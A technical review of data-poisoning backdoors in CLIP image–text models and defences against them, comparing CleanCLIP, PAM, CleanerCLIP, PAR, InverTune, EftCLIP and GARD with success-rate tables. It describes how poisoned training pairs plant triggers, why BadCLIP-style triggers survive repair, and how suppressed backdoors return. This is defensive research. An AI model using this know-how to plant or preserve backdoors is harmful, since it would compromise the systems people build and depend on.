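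After supervised fine-tuning, the distance between the embeddings of an image and its copy with the Blended trigger was 0.71, a similarity of 0.645. After CleanCLIP, the distance was smaller, at 0.57, but the ASR for that attack was higher. The distance therefore measures how strongly the trigger changes an image's embedding, but not whether that change makes the model give the attacker's answer.

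This near-perfect removal sacrifices most of what makes CLIP useful. The defender needs labels for every class, and the result is a classifier for those classes only. Bansal and colleagues did not measure how well the changed image encoder still matched the unchanged text encoder, but the image encoder changed so much that zero-shot classification and searching images by description would presumably suffer badly. CleanCLIP keeps those abilities and is not much worse as the basis for a classifier. A small classifier trained on the embeddings of the repaired BadNet model reached 40% accuracy, the same as before the repair, with an ASR of 3.73%.

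## Removal: what counts as a cleaned model and when CleanCLIP reaches it

After CleanCLIP, three of the four original backdoors still worked on about one in ten triggered images. Whether such a model counts as clean depends on the definition of removal.

### What removal means

A backdoor is gone if the trigger affects the repaired model no more than it affects a model never trained on the poisoned data, and if further training restores the trigger's effect no sooner than it would create that effect in the never-poisoned model. Researchers usually check only the attack success rate (ASR), which can be low for reasons other than removal.

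The backdoor may be weaker but still present. If the trigger works on 10% of images, an attacker who can choose among 20 unrelated photographs has about an 88% chance of finding at least one that works.

The repair may also have suppressed the backdoor. The model then no longer responds to the trigger but keeps most of what it needs to respond, and a little more training can restore the response.

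A low ASR may also mean that the tester used the wrong trigger, since ASR is measured for one particular pattern. A defender who has to guess the pattern, or reconstruct it from the model, can measure an ASR of 0% on a model whose real backdoor works perfectly. Researchers who plant the backdoor themselves don't have this problem because they know the trigger.

### The 5% rule

Verma and colleagues count a model as cleaned if its ASR is at most 5%. A model that guesses at random would pass, so they also look at accuracy. They save a copy of the model (a checkpoint) after every epoch of the repair and report the highest clean accuracy among the checkpoints that pass:

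$$A^{*}=\max_{m\,:\,\text{ASR}(m)\,\le\,5\%}\text{accuracy}(m).$$

Suppose a repair produces three checkpoints. The first has 23% accuracy and 40% ASR, the second 19% and 4%, and the third 12% and 1%. Then $A^{*}$ is 19%. If the model started at 24%, the repair removed about a fifth of its accuracy.

By this rule, three of Bansal and colleagues' four headline results would not count as cleaned models. Only the WaNet result passes, with an ASR of 0.1%; the others range from 9.8% to 11.08%. All four would pass under a 12% limit. Their repaired copy of OpenAI's CLIP also fails, with an ASR of 17%. So do the later tests of a simple patch on that model by Singh and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues, where the lowest ASR was 6.4%. The small models with only 75 or 300 poisoned pairs pass.

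Verma and colleagues nevertheless describe CleanCLIP as able to reach an ASR of 5% without hurting accuracy, and in some of their own tests it did. Bansal and colleagues used one default learning rate for their headline results, whereas Verma and colleagues tried a dozen or more, checked the ASR after each of 20 epochs, and kept the best checkpoint. This search probably explains much of the difference between the two sets of results.

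The 5% limit is a convention, and a fairly generous one. OpenAI's original CLIP had an ASR of 0% for the patch, whereas at 5% an attacker with 20 photographs still has about a 64% chance of at least one of them working.

### Models that trained with both losses

Adding a self-supervised loss to CLIP's original training tends to raise zero-shot accuracy. SLIP, a variant of CLIP, does this for images, and several other methods do something similar. CleanCLIP relies on the same kind of loss to repair a model, so Verma and colleagues tested whether the repair still works on a model trained with that loss from the start.

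They trained ResNet-50 models on CC3M with 1,500 poisoned pairs and on six million pairs from CC12M with 3,000, a poison rate of 0.05% in both cases. The trigger was the usual square patch. For each dataset, they trained one model with the CLIP loss alone and another with both losses. All four had an ASR above 99%. They then repaired the models with 100,000 clean pairs and tried between 12 and 23 learning rates.

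| Training pairs | Loss in original training | Accuracy before | Best accuracy with ASR ≤ 5% | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 million | CLIP loss only | 16.00% | 16.49% | +3% |
| 3 million | both | 17.04% | 14.16% | −17% |
| 6 million | CLIP loss only | 23.76% | 24.04% | +1% |
| 6 million | both | 23.86% | 13.05% | −45% |

Models trained with the CLIP loss alone lost no accuracy under CleanCLIP. The model trained on six million pairs with both the CLIP loss and a self-supervised loss lost almost half its accuracy before its attack success rate fell to 5%. Fine-tuning with only one of the two losses worked poorly on every model, as Bansal and colleagues had also found.

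Verma and colleagues then varied the attack, the starting point and the network, always with six million pairs. The figures are again relative changes in accuracy at an ASR of 5% or less.

| Variation | CLIP loss only | Both losses |
|---|---|---|
| Label-consistent poisoning | +10% | −16% |
| Patch added by fine-tuning OpenAI's CLIP | −17% | −33% |
| Patch, vision transformer trained from scratch | −30% | −41% |

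The model trained with both losses did worse every time. But the last two rows show that training with the CLIP loss alone doesn't guarantee that a model can be cleaned without losing much accuracy. The copy of OpenAI's CLIP started at about 60% accuracy and had to drop to about 50% to count as cleaned, while its counterpart trained with both losses fell to about 40%. Singh and colleagues had found a similar drop, with an accuracy of about 50% at an ASR of 16.8%. The transformer lost 30% even without the extra loss, and the gap between the two kinds of training was the smallest of all the comparisons.

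Verma and colleagues measured an ASR of 88.01% before the repair in label-consistent models originally trained with both losses, while Bansal and colleagues measured 0.01%. The poison rate was the same, but the amount of data and the training settings differed, and neither paper explains the gap. A developer therefore can't count on the extra loss to prevent this kind of backdoor.

### Why the extra loss might protect a backdoor

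One possible explanation is that minimising the self-supervised loss again may hardly change the encoders, because after 64 epochs with this loss they already match images with their altered copies. Verma and colleagues tested this by adding a different objective to the repair. They sorted the clean images into 1,000 groups, either with a much more accurate image–text model called SigLIP or by clustering the backdoored model's own representations. They then trained the image encoder to predict each image's group while also minimising the usual two losses. This did not successfully remove the backdoor. They concluded that the original training had planted the backdoor more strongly, and that the overlap in training objectives between the two stages did not fully explain the failure.

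The self-supervised loss could still have lost its effect through overuse, because the grouping objective, though new to the model, could have failed for a different reason. The clean images contain no triggers, so training the encoder to sort them into groups need not change how it responds to a square of noise.

"More strongly" is also hard to define except as "harder to remove". The ASR doesn't measure it. In all four pairs of models with published ASRs, the model trained with both losses had a lower ASR before the repair, though sometimes only slightly. The largest difference was between the copies of OpenAI's CLIP, at 90.24% and 99.20%, and the backdoor with the lower ASR was harder to remove.

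A more specific explanation starts from Singh and colleagues' finding that the self-supervised loss can remove a backdoor if the image alterations it uses disturb the trigger. If a model has been trained with such alterations from the start, any backdoor it has learned must work despite them. The backdoor may rely on features of the patch that recolouring and rotation leave intact, in which case more of them would do little. This is a guess, but researchers could test it by training with one set of alterations and repairing with another.

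Verma and colleagues also tried two methods that act on the weights directly. One adds a heavy penalty on the weights during fine-tuning. The other, "shrink and perturb", multiplies all the weights by a factor below 1 and adds random noise before fine-tuning. Neither gave a clean model that kept its accuracy. They also found no clear trend when they gave the self-supervised loss two to eight times as much weight, although Bansal and colleagues had seen the ASR fall steadily as they raised this weight on a model trained with the CLIP loss alone.

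When Verma and colleagues ran the repair on the six-million-pair model for up to 100 epochs instead of 20, the loss of accuracy fell from 45% to about 24%, which corresponds to an accuracy of roughly 18%. They still call this a failure, and by their standard it is, but the 45% loss was partly due to the shorter training.

When the clean data was doubled to 200,000 pairs, the loss was much larger, at about 90%. This is more likely due to a coarser search over learning rates than to the extra data. Verma and colleagues tried ten learning rates between 0.00003 and 0.001 with the smaller set, but only one in that range with the larger. $A^{*}$ is a maximum over all the checkpoints, so a coarser search can easily miss the good ones.

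### What the comparison can't show about cause

The models in each pair differed in batch size as well as loss. Those trained with the CLIP loss alone used batches of 256 image-caption pairs, and those trained with both losses used batches of 128. Halving the batch size doubles the number of updates in each epoch and means each image is compared with about half as many wrong captions. Either change could affect how strongly a model learns the trigger. Every comparison included this difference, so their agreement doesn't rule out batch size as a cause.

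Verma and colleagues also selected the models by different rules. They took the CLIP-loss model at the epoch where its accuracy was highest, and the model trained with both losses at the epoch where its accuracy came closest to that figure. Matching accuracies makes the results easier to interpret, but training with both losses eventually gave higher accuracy, so the second model was probably at an earlier and less settled stage of training when the repair began.

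The search for a learning rate was also uneven, but that can't easily explain the result. On six million pairs, the search covered 23 learning rates for the model trained with both losses and only 12 for the other, so the model with both losses had more chances to do well. On three million pairs, it covered the same 13 rates for both models. This is the fairest comparison, and it shows one of the smaller gaps, a gain of 3% against a loss of 17%.

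The experiments don't appear to have been repeated with different random seeds, so we can't tell how much these figures vary by chance. The differences are consistently in the same direction, so something about the second kind of training probably matters. Showing that the self-supervised loss itself is responsible would require models trained with the same batch size, several seeds, and different amounts of that loss.

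Verma and colleagues advise developers who train on web data to use the CLIP loss alone and accept slightly lower accuracy, so that CleanCLIP can repair the model later. Their results support this for a ResNet trained from scratch, but the advice helps much less for a vision transformer, where repair was difficult with or without the extra loss. It also conflicts with Huang and colleagues' finding that adding a self-supervised loss after filtering the data lowered the ASR and raised accuracy. A developer who can filter the data well would probably gain more from the extra loss than from keeping later repair easy, though no experiment compares the two plans.

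### A few poisoned pairs in the clean data

CleanCLIP assumes that the fine-tuning data contain no poison. Verma and colleagues broke this assumption by including 5 or 10 poisoned pairs among the 100,000 used for fine-tuning. Even with 10, the proportion of poisoned pairs was one fifth of that in the model's original training data.

Five pairs were enough to seriously impair cleaning. Models trained with the CLIP loss alone kept their accuracy, but their ASR stayed at around 30–50%. The six-million-pair model trained with both losses lost about 80% of its accuracy before its ASR fell to 5%. The ASR of the corresponding three-million-pair model never fell below 90%.

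That last result may look worse than it is. Verma and colleagues tried learning rates only up to 0.00003 on the three-million-pair models here, but had gone up to 0.004 with perfectly clean data. The model trained with both losses might have needed a higher rate than any they tried in this test. The comparison between the two three-million-pair models is still fair, because both went through the same limited search.

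The damage makes sense because CleanCLIP still uses the CLIP loss, which teaches the model the backdoor again from the poisoned pairs, while the self-supervised loss is meant to weaken it. Over 20 epochs, the model trains on each of the five pairs 20 times.

Five pairs in 100,000 is a demanding standard for web data, since a random sample of CC3M that size may contain about 30 of the repeated birthday cakes. A sensible precaution, which Verma and colleagues did not try, would be to run an outlier detector on the fine-tuning data first. The defender already has the backdoored model, and the poisoned images should stand out in its embeddings. Discarding 10% of the pairs would still leave 90,000.

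### Knowing when to stop

The best accuracies in the tables come from checkpoints that Verma and colleagues chose by measuring the ASR with the real trigger. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't do this. In the earlier three-checkpoint example, that defender would see only the accuracies (23%, 19% and 12%) and would naturally choose the first checkpoint, which still has an ASR of 40%.

How much this matters depends on how accuracy and ASR change during the repair. For the six-million-pair model trained with the CLIP loss alone, they changed smoothly and settled at a good combination, so the defender can run the repair for as long as the budget allows and keep the final model. For the model trained with both losses, they changed erratically. The best checkpoint came partway through, and further fine-tuning could lower the accuracy and raise the ASR again. The 13.05% in the table is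 therefore the best case, picked from 460 checkpoints (23 learning rates times 20 epochs). A defender who can't measure the ASR would probably end up with a less accurate model, a working backdoor or both.

Settings that remove one backdoor can fail on another. With 10,000 clean pairs, Bansal and colleagues reduced WaNet's attack success rate to 0.16%, while the patch trigger still worked 53% of the time. A defender who plants a known backdoor in another model and finds the settings that remove it therefore can't assume that the same settings will clean the suspect model.

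A defender could also measure the ASR with a trigger reconstructed from the model, but the figure would be misleading if the search found a natural backdoor instead of the attacker's.

In the runs with erratic paths, the ASR could rise again while the model was training only on clean data. A backdoor that had been removed should not come back without new poison, so the backdoor was only suppressed in at least some of the checkpoints with a low ASR.

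### Backdoors that return

In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) repaired backdoored versions of ordinary image classifiers with five existing methods, then trained each repaired network for five more epochs on a small set of images, a few of which were poisoned. If the backdoor were gone, the network should relearn it no faster than a network that had never been poisoned would learn it.

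The table gives results for CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 and a poison rate of 5%. Each cell shows the ASR after the repair, then after the further training. ISSBA is the attack that adds different faint noise to each image. ANP prunes neurons that seem to serve the backdoor. I-BAU, FT-SAM and FST fine-tune the network on clean images in different ways. BTI reconstructs the trigger and trains the network to ignore it.

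| Network | BadNet | Blended | ISSBA | Label-consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never poisoned | 0.57% / 0.20% | 0.90% / 8.12% | 0.61% / 1.26% | 0.81% / 1.33% |
| ANP | 4.24% / 100% | 0.30% / 54.93% | 0.44% / 82.74% | 0.92% / 97.92% |
| I-BAU | 1.61% / 100% | 5.77% / 100% | 1.63% / 93.99% | 2.49% / 99.29% |
| FT-SAM | 2.14% / 100% | 2.01% / 78.93% | 4.80% / 72.20% | 3.14% / 97.91% |
| FST | 0.78% / 100% | 0.81% / 99.87% | 0.63% / 85.53% | 0.41% / 90.36% |
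| BTI | 1.08% / 100% | 0.00% / 99.8% | 2.46% / 68.57% | 2.64% / 99.97% |
| Repaired with the real trigger | 0.94% / 1.08% | 3.37% / 4.93% | 0.53% / 2.47% | 0.52% / 0.41% |

By the 5% rule, 19 of the 20 results for the five existing methods count as cleaned, but after the extra training the ASR was above 50% in all 20. The never-poisoned network was trained on the same images and its ASR stayed below 10%, so the repaired networks must have kept some of the backdoor.

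The test depends on using very few poisoned images. In the CIFAR-10 tests, between one and ten of the 1,000 images were poisoned, depending on the attack. Min and colleagues used five for BadNet and note that ten would have raised the ASR of a never-poisoned network considerably. They measured a difference in how quickly networks learn the trigger, which is visible only when the number of poisoned images is within a narrow range.

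The extra training images in Min and colleagues' experiments always included some poison, so the experiments did not show that a backdoor comes back after further training on clean data. The closest real case is a customer who fine-tunes a repaired model on new data that happen to contain a few of the attacker's images. Min and colleagues also report that an attacker who can't change the weights could reactivate the backdoors by altering the inputs, which raised the average attack success rate (ASR) by about 66 percentage points.

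The last row of the table shows that lasting removal is possible. In that case, the defender knew the real trigger, added it to some of the clean images and trained the network to give the correct labels. This closely resembles the relabelling repair that Chen and colleagues proposed alongside Activation Clustering. BTI follows the same idea with a reconstructed trigger, but its repairs did not last. The approximate trigger reduced the ASR to a few per cent but evidently missed part of what the network had learned.

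To see why, Min and colleagues mixed the weights of each backdoored network, $W_0$, with those of its repaired version, $W_1$:

$$W_t=(1-t)\,W_0+t\,W_1.$$

At $t=1$ the mixture is the repaired network, and lowering $t$ moves it towards the backdoored one. After repair with the existing methods, the ASR exceeded 20% for some mixtures with only a little more than half their weight from the backdoored network, whereas after repair with the real trigger it stayed near zero until that share passed 80%. The existing methods had apparently stopped soon after the backdoor stopped working, so a small change to the network could restore it.

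Their own method, Path-Aware Minimization (PAM), tries to move the network farther away. It trains on clean images and on images with BTI's reconstructed trigger and correct labels. Before each update, it takes a step of length $\rho$ back towards the backdoored weights and calculates the update from there:

$$\min_{W}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{L}\left(f\left(W+\rho\,\frac{W_0-W}{\lVert W_0-W\rVert};\,x\right),\,y\right)\right].$$

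If a backdoor stopped working at a distance of 3 from the original weights, ordinary fine-tuning might stop at 3.1. With $\rho=0.9$, the network has to give correct answers even after its weights move 0.9 back towards the original, so training is pushed to continue to about 3.9.

On CIFAR-10, PAM's average ASR after the extra training was between 3.7% and 5.0%, depending on the network and the poison rate, and clean accuracy fell by about two points or less. On Tiny-ImageNet, which is harder and has 200 classes, the average ASR was 7.48% and PAM lowered accuracy by about five points. On CIFAR-10, Min and colleagues used a larger $\rho$ for BadNet and label-consistent poisoning than for the other two attacks, but a defender who doesn't know the attack couldn't adjust $\rho$ this way. They suggest choosing $\rho$ based on how much clean accuracy the defender is willing to lose, and found that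 results changed little once $\rho$ exceeded 0.3.

These experiments used classifiers, so they don't establish how a CLIP model repaired with CleanCLIP would behave. In a partly similar case, five poisoned pairs per 100,000 in the fine-tuning data preserved a CLIP model's backdoor during the repair, although so few would probably not have created one in a fresh model.

The poison rates also differ. Min and colleagues used 1% to 10% and avoided lower rates because, according to earlier work, most of these repairs have trouble removing a backdoor when the poison is very rare. Bansal and colleagues poisoned CLIP at rates hundreds of times lower and found that rarer poison was easier to remove. They judged removal by the ASR alone, so rare poison may leave less behind in CLIP, or it may only be easier to suppress.

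## Triggers that resemble their target: CleanCLIP's weak point and later defences

CleanCLIP trains only on clean pairs, so it weakens the model's response to a trigger only as a side effect. This is reasonable to expect when the trigger is a square of random noise and the target is a banana, because clean training would never place the two close together. It is less reasonable when the model already represents the trigger as somewhat similar to a banana. Clean training would then place triggered pictures fairly close to the target even without poisoning, so the poisoning adds only a small shift, and further training on clean data does little to remove the similarity that was already there.

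Suppose a triggered picture of a dog has a similarity of 0.20 with the dog caption. If the trigger is a noise patch, the picture's similarity with the banana caption is 0.10 in an unpoisoned model, and poisoning raises it to 0.35. A repair that undoes 80% of the increase lowers it to 0.15, so the model classifies the picture as a dog again. If the trigger resembles a banana, the similarity with the banana caption is already 0.19 before poisoning. Poisoning again raises it to 0.35, but the same repair lowers it only to about 0.22, so the model still classifies the picture as a banana.

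BadCLIP, an attack presented at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2024, exploits this weakness and usually keeps most of its success after CleanCLIP is applied. Singh and colleagues point out that the attacker needs access to the model to prepare the trigger. This is realistic when the victim starts from a public model such as OpenAI's CLIP.

### How much of BadCLIP survives CleanCLIP

The best measurements come from papers that propose rival defences. *CleanerCLIP* (Xun, Liang and colleagues, 2024) and *InverTune* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) report much the same test as Wang and colleagues ran. Each team planted BadCLIP in OpenAI's CLIP by training the model further on 500,000 pairs from CC3M, 1,500 of them poisoned, and then ran CleanCLIP with 500,000 clean pairs. ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32 are vision transformers that split an image into squares 16 or 32 pixels wide, and ResNet-101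 is a deeper version of ResNet-50.

| Test | Image encoder | ASR before | ASR, plain fine-tuning | ASR, CleanCLIP | Reduction by CleanCLIP (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xun and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 99.27% | 96.22% | 69.87% | 29.4 |
| Sun and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 98.36% | 86.03% | 75.17% | 23.2 |
| Sun and colleagues | ResNet-101 | 83.17% | 58.29% | 42.53% | 40.6 |
| Sun and colleagues | ViT-B/16 | 99.90% | 83.75% | 80.33% | 19.6 |
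| Sun and colleagues | ViT-B/32 | 99.23% | 91.61% | 79.36% | 19.9 |
| Wang and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 99.38% | 89.68% | 19.97% | 79.4 |
| Wang and colleagues | ViT-B/32 | 99.94% | 89.61% | 77.48% | 22.5 |

The exception is Wang and colleagues' ResNet-50, where only a fifth of the attacks still worked after CleanCLIP. Sun and colleagues used the same encoder, target ("mushroom") and number of clean pairs, but measured an attack success rate of 75.17%. Neither paper explains the gap. In all seven tests, CleanCLIP also lowered clean accuracy by between three and eight points.

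Most of this failure comes from the trigger rather than the set-up. In Xun and colleagues' experiments, CleanCLIP reduced BadNet's ASR from 91.28% to 1.88% with the same encoder and clean data. The choice of target made little difference. When Sun and colleagues changed it to "banana", "lemon" or "ski", the ASR after CleanCLIP was between 72.82% and 77.75%.

### Where the triggered pictures lie

Xun and colleagues attribute the failure to where BadCLIP places triggered images in the embedding space. In their account, an ordinary backdoor creates a new cluster of triggered images, which CleanCLIP's self-supervised loss can break up. BadCLIP instead moves triggered images into the region that genuine examples of the target already occupy, so there is no separate cluster to break up.

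Sun and colleagues, however, plotted the embeddings of clean, triggered and adversarially altered pictures and found that the BadCLIP pictures formed a separate cluster from the real mushrooms. They used t-SNE, which draws high-dimensional points on a flat page and keeps neighbours together but can exaggerate the gaps between groups. The triggered pictures were still more similar to the target's caption than to their original captions, which is enough for the attack to work in zero-shot classification. Bansal and colleagues had found the same pattern for the Blended attack, which CleanCLIP handled well.

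Wang and colleagues found that the average similarity between a picture and its BadCLIP copy was 0.309 in their ViT-B/32 model, so the trigger made a large change that a defence could correct if it could act on it. This makes it doubtful that BadCLIP pictures merge with the target, even if the attack brings them closer to it than a noise patch would. CleanCLIP may fail here because its image alterations do not disturb the trigger, which is how Singh and colleagues explain its other failures.

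### CleanerCLIP: altering what the captions mean

CleanerCLIP keeps both of CleanCLIP's losses and adds a third that works on the captions. Xun and colleagues consider CleanCLIP's own caption alterations too weak to change the meaning. Their method changes it deliberately:

1. In each epoch, pick a small random sample of the clean pairs.
2. Reduce each caption to its core. "A small dog chases a red ball across the lawn" becomes "small dog chases red ball".
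3. Make a false version by replacing the adjectives, the verb or the nouns, for example "small dog carries red ball". The replacements come from lists of 3,000 words compiled with the WordNet dictionary and ChatGPT.
4. Train the model to match the picture to the true short caption and not to the false ones.

Xun and colleagues argue that the random replacements disrupt any link the attacker has built between the trigger and the target's meaning. It is less obvious how changing captions weakens a trigger in pictures. Perhaps the new loss moves the target's caption embedding away from the embeddings of pictures that contain the trigger, but the paper does not measure this.

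Against BadCLIP, the method reduced ASR to 17.85%, compared with 69.87% for CleanCLIP. Xun and colleagues report the difference as 52.02%, meaning percentage points. Clean accuracy fell from 58.77% to 51.29%, about a point lower than with CleanCLIP. The method still fails the 5% rule, and the target was among the model's top ten answers for 28.08% of triggered pictures.

Two features of the test favoured the defence. Xun and colleagues altered 3,000 captions per epoch for BadCLIP but only 1,000 for the other attacks, and a defender who doesn't know the attack could not match the number to it. This matters little, because such a defender could always alter 3,000, and going from 50 to 3,000 lowered accuracy by only a quarter of a point. The second advantage matters more, because they took the clean pairs for the repair from the same 500,000-pair subset they had used for the attack, so the defender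 apparently held the unaltered originals of the poisoned pairs.

CleanerCLIP did worse on vision transformers than on ResNets. Sun and colleagues measured a remaining attack success rate (ASR) of 3.25% on ResNet-101 and 21.16% on ResNet-50, but 31.17% on ViT-B/16 and 64.60% on ViT-B/32. Xun and colleagues did not test triggers in the text.

### Perturb and Recover: moving the whole model

Singh and colleagues had concluded that CleanCLIP removes difficult triggers only when the model drifts far from its original state. Their own defence, Perturb and Recover (PAR), makes that drift the goal. For a batch of clean pairs, let $S_I$ be the average squared distance between each picture's embedding in the current model and in the poisoned one, and let $S_T$ be the same for captions. PAR minimises

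$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}}-\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mathbb{1}[S_I\le\tau]\,S_I+\mathbb{1}[S_T\le\tau]\,S_T\right),$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The model gains by moving its embeddings away from their old positions until the distance passes the threshold $\tau$. From then on only the ordinary CLIP loss remains, and it repairs the match between pictures and captions. A threshold of 0.5, for example, would push the model until the average similarity between old and new embeddings had fallen to 0.75.

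The method assumes that clean pairs can restore the ordinary associations after such a move, but not the false one. It makes no assumption about the trigger's shape and alters images only slightly, with faint noise and a very small blanked-out square.

With 250,000 clean pairs and a ResNet-50, PAR reduced the ASR of a noise patch from 99.2% to 6.3% and that of the Blended attack from 99.4% to zero. For the trigger that CleanCLIP had left at 42.4%, PAR lowered the ASR to 18.1%. Clean accuracy fell by about four points, roughly as much as with CleanCLIP. Singh and colleagues also report that synthetic pairs made with a text-to-image model were enough for PAR to completely clean a model with a difficult patch trigger, which would help a defender without trusted captioned images.

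Sun and colleagues found that PAR left BadCLIP with an ASR of 17.78% on ResNet-50 and 1.17% on ResNet-101. The target mattered more than it had for CleanCLIP, with an ASR of 11.72% for "ski" and 36.07% for "lemon". The recovery phase may restore part of a trigger's natural resemblance to its target, which would make some targets harder to clean than others, but nobody has tested this explanation.

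### From adversarial pictures to a reconstructed trigger

An adversarial perturbation is a change to a picture, computed to fool a model. In a backdoored model, these changes tend to push pictures towards the attacker's target, even when the person computing them doesn't know what it is, because the poisoning has made pictures easier to push in that direction. Several defences rely on this tendency.

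Adversarial Backdoor Defense (Kuang, Liang and colleagues, 2024) applies this directly. It computes perturbations that fool the poisoned model, uses them as stand-ins for the unknown trigger, and trains the model to stop responding to them.

Sun and colleagues argue that adversarial pictures are not similar enough to backdoored ones to stand in for them. In their plots, adversarial pictures lay far from BadCLIP pictures, although both produced the target label. Their defence, InverTune, therefore uses adversarial perturbation only to identify the target label, and then reconstructs a trigger for that label.

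To find the target, InverTune computes a single perturbation that makes the model misclassify pictures in general, then looks for the class whose share of the model's predictions rises most. In a model whose target was "mushroom", that class's share rose by 97.23% (presumably percentage points). The only other class with a notable rise was "agaric", a kind of mushroom, at 2.13%.

Next it searches for a pattern $t$ and a mask $m$ that says where the pattern goes. With $x$ as the original picture, the altered picture is

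$$\tilde{x}=m\odot t+(1-m)\odot x,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The search rewards an $\tilde{x}$ that matches the target's caption. It also penalises a large mask, a visible change to the picture and a large change to its embedding. For BadCLIP, the reconstructed trigger itself had an ASR of 89.72%.

In its last step, InverTune changes only part of the model. It finds the layers where the activations of clean and triggered pictures differ most, then uses k-means to group the neurons in those layers by how strongly the trigger affects them. It trains the most affected neurons to respond to a triggered picture as they do to the clean one, while keeping each clean picture's similarity to its caption unchanged.

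The whole procedure used 50,000 ImageNet pictures, a tenth of the number of pairs given to the rival methods, and the last step needs only 64. It reduced BadCLIP's ASR to 0.49% on ResNet-50, and to between 0.09% and 1.00% on the other three encoders. Clean accuracy fell by 3.1 points on ResNet-50 and 7.0 on ViT-B/16. When Sun and colleagues skipped the reconstruction and fine-tuned with the adversarial perturbation instead, the ASR was 54.33%. This is indirect evidence against the approach of Adversarial Backdoor Defense, because they weren't testing that method's own procedure.

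InverTune depends on identifying the right target. Wang and colleagues tested this with a BadCLIP model whose target was "banana" and whose trigger covered the whole image. InverTune's first step, which uses a local patch, wrongly identified "screen" as the target, and the repair reduced the ASR only from 93.77% to 72.62%. When they supplied the correct target, the ASR fell to 3.45% with the same clean accuracy. A whole-image trigger doesn't always cause this problem, since InverTune reduced the Blended attack's ASR to 1.98% on ViT-B/32 in the same paper.

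*CLIP-Inspector* (2026) applies trigger reconstruction to CLIP models that a supplier has adapted by prompt tuning, which trains the text prompts around the class names. It reconstructs a trigger for every class and picks the class with the most anomalous result. The defender then adds that trigger to clean labelled pictures and trains the model to classify them correctly, which brought the ASR below 10%. Trying every class is practical for a fixed list of labels, but an attacker may target a caption that is not on any list.

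### EftCLIP: asking a second model what is in the picture

*Robust Defense Strategies for Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (Hossain, Sajeeda and colleagues, 2025) describes EftCLIP, another way to find the target before the repair. The poisoned CLIP model lists the objects it recognises in a picture, and a segmentation model, which outlines objects, tries to locate each one. If CLIP's first answer is "umbrella" but the segmentation model finds no umbrella, the label is suspect. EftCLIP also cuts out the regions that the segmentation model did find and has CLIP classify them separately.

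EftCLIP then assembles a clean fine-tuning set in which the affected labels appear more often, and trains on it with CleanCLIP's losses and settings. Its advantage over CleanCLIP is small:

| Model | ASR before | ASR, CleanCLIP | ASR, EftCLIP | Clean accuracy, CleanCLIP | Clean accuracy, EftCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP | 94.60% | 17.00% | 13.87% | 57.00% | 58.20% |
| Trained on CC3M | 99.94% | 10.60% | 9.70% | 18.10% | 19.42% |

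The difference in the first row is 3.13 percentage points, and even that may not come from a like-for-like test. Hossain and colleagues used "umbrella" as the target, but their figures for the poisoned model and for CleanCLIP are identical to those of Bansal and colleagues, who used "banana". Hossain and colleagues describe their fine-tuning sets as compact, but the sets contain 100,000 and 250,000 pairs, as many as Bansal and colleagues used.

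The detection step also needs pictures that carry the trigger, so a defender who has only clean pictures would have nothing to detect. Hossain and colleagues added the real trigger to 500 or 1,000 pictures and detected it in 87% to 90% of them. Someone who runs a public service might collect triggered pictures from actual attacks, so the method could still be useful after an incident.

Hossain and colleagues did not test BadCLIP. Their comparison with a second model should work wherever the triggered images lie in CLIP's embedding space, as long as the trigger doesn't also fool the segmentation model. But the repair uses CleanCLIP's losses, so it probably shares CleanCLIP's weakness. They leave invisible triggers to future work, although they did test one, WaNet, and reduced its ASR from 94.17% to 12.30%.

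### GARD: repairing the sensitivity instead of the trigger

Wang and colleagues also start from adversarial perturbations, but their defence, GARD, needs neither the target nor the trigger. It assumes that a picture without a trigger still has roughly the right embedding, since an attacker wants the model to behave normally on such pictures. That embedding can serve as a fixed reference. For each batch of clean pictures, GARD does the following:

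1. Search for a faint change to the whole picture, at most 8 of the 255 brightness levels per pixel, that moves the embedding as far as possible.
2. Search separately for a patch of 32 by 32 pixels in the centre that does the same.
3. Train the model to bring both altered pictures back to the embedding of the original.

Write $x^g$ for the picture with the faint change, $x^p$ for the one with the patch and $f$ for the image encoder. The loss, averaged over the batch, is

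$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}}+0.8\left[1-\cos\left(f(x^g),f(x)\right)\right]+0.8\left[1-\cos\left(f(x^p),f(x)\right)\right],$$

with $f(x)$ held fixed in the last two terms. If a patch reduces the similarity to 0.3, its term is $0.8 \times 0.7 = 0.56$, and training has a strong reason to make the encoder less sensitive to that patch. The searches start again with every batch, so the model has to resist a changing set of perturbations.

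A preliminary experiment suggests that such searches find the backdoor. On a BadCLIP model, a patch computed without knowledge of the target class raised that class's probability the most out of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, although the patch was larger than the real trigger and in a different place. The average rise was only 3.43 percentage points, so the patch was far from a copy of the trigger.

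With 20,000 ImageNet pictures, GARD reduced BadCLIP's ASR to 0.82% on ViT-B/32 and 0.03% on ResNet-50. ASR stayed below 1% for all six attacks on both encoders. On ViT-B/32, the average similarity between a picture and its copy with the BadCLIP trigger rose from 0.309 to 0.993, so the trigger had lost nearly all its effect on the embedding. This is better evidence of removal than a low ASR alone, though Wang and colleagues did not train the repaired model further to see whether the backdoor returned.

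Both searches are necessary. Without the patch term, BadCLIP's attack success rate (ASR) was 99.84%. Without the term for faint changes, BadCLIP's ASR fell to 0.31%, but an attack with a trigger spread over the whole picture still had an ASR of 36.63%. Ordinary adversarial training, which uses only faint changes, left BadCLIP's ASR at 76.58% on the ResNet.

In the BadCLIP test, GARD raised ViT-B/32's accuracy from 60.58% to 61.01%. It had an advantage because its clean data are ImageNet pictures with captions such as "a photo of a mushroom", and the test measures accuracy on ImageNet. Training on the same pictures with the CLIP loss alone raised accuracy to 62.66%, so GARD's two extra terms lowered it by about 1.7 points. On ResNet-50, accuracy fell by 3.5 points despite the same advantage. GARD used 20,000 pairs from CC3M for a separate test of matching pictures with captions, where accuracy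 fell by two points for BadCLIP and by almost eight for another attack.

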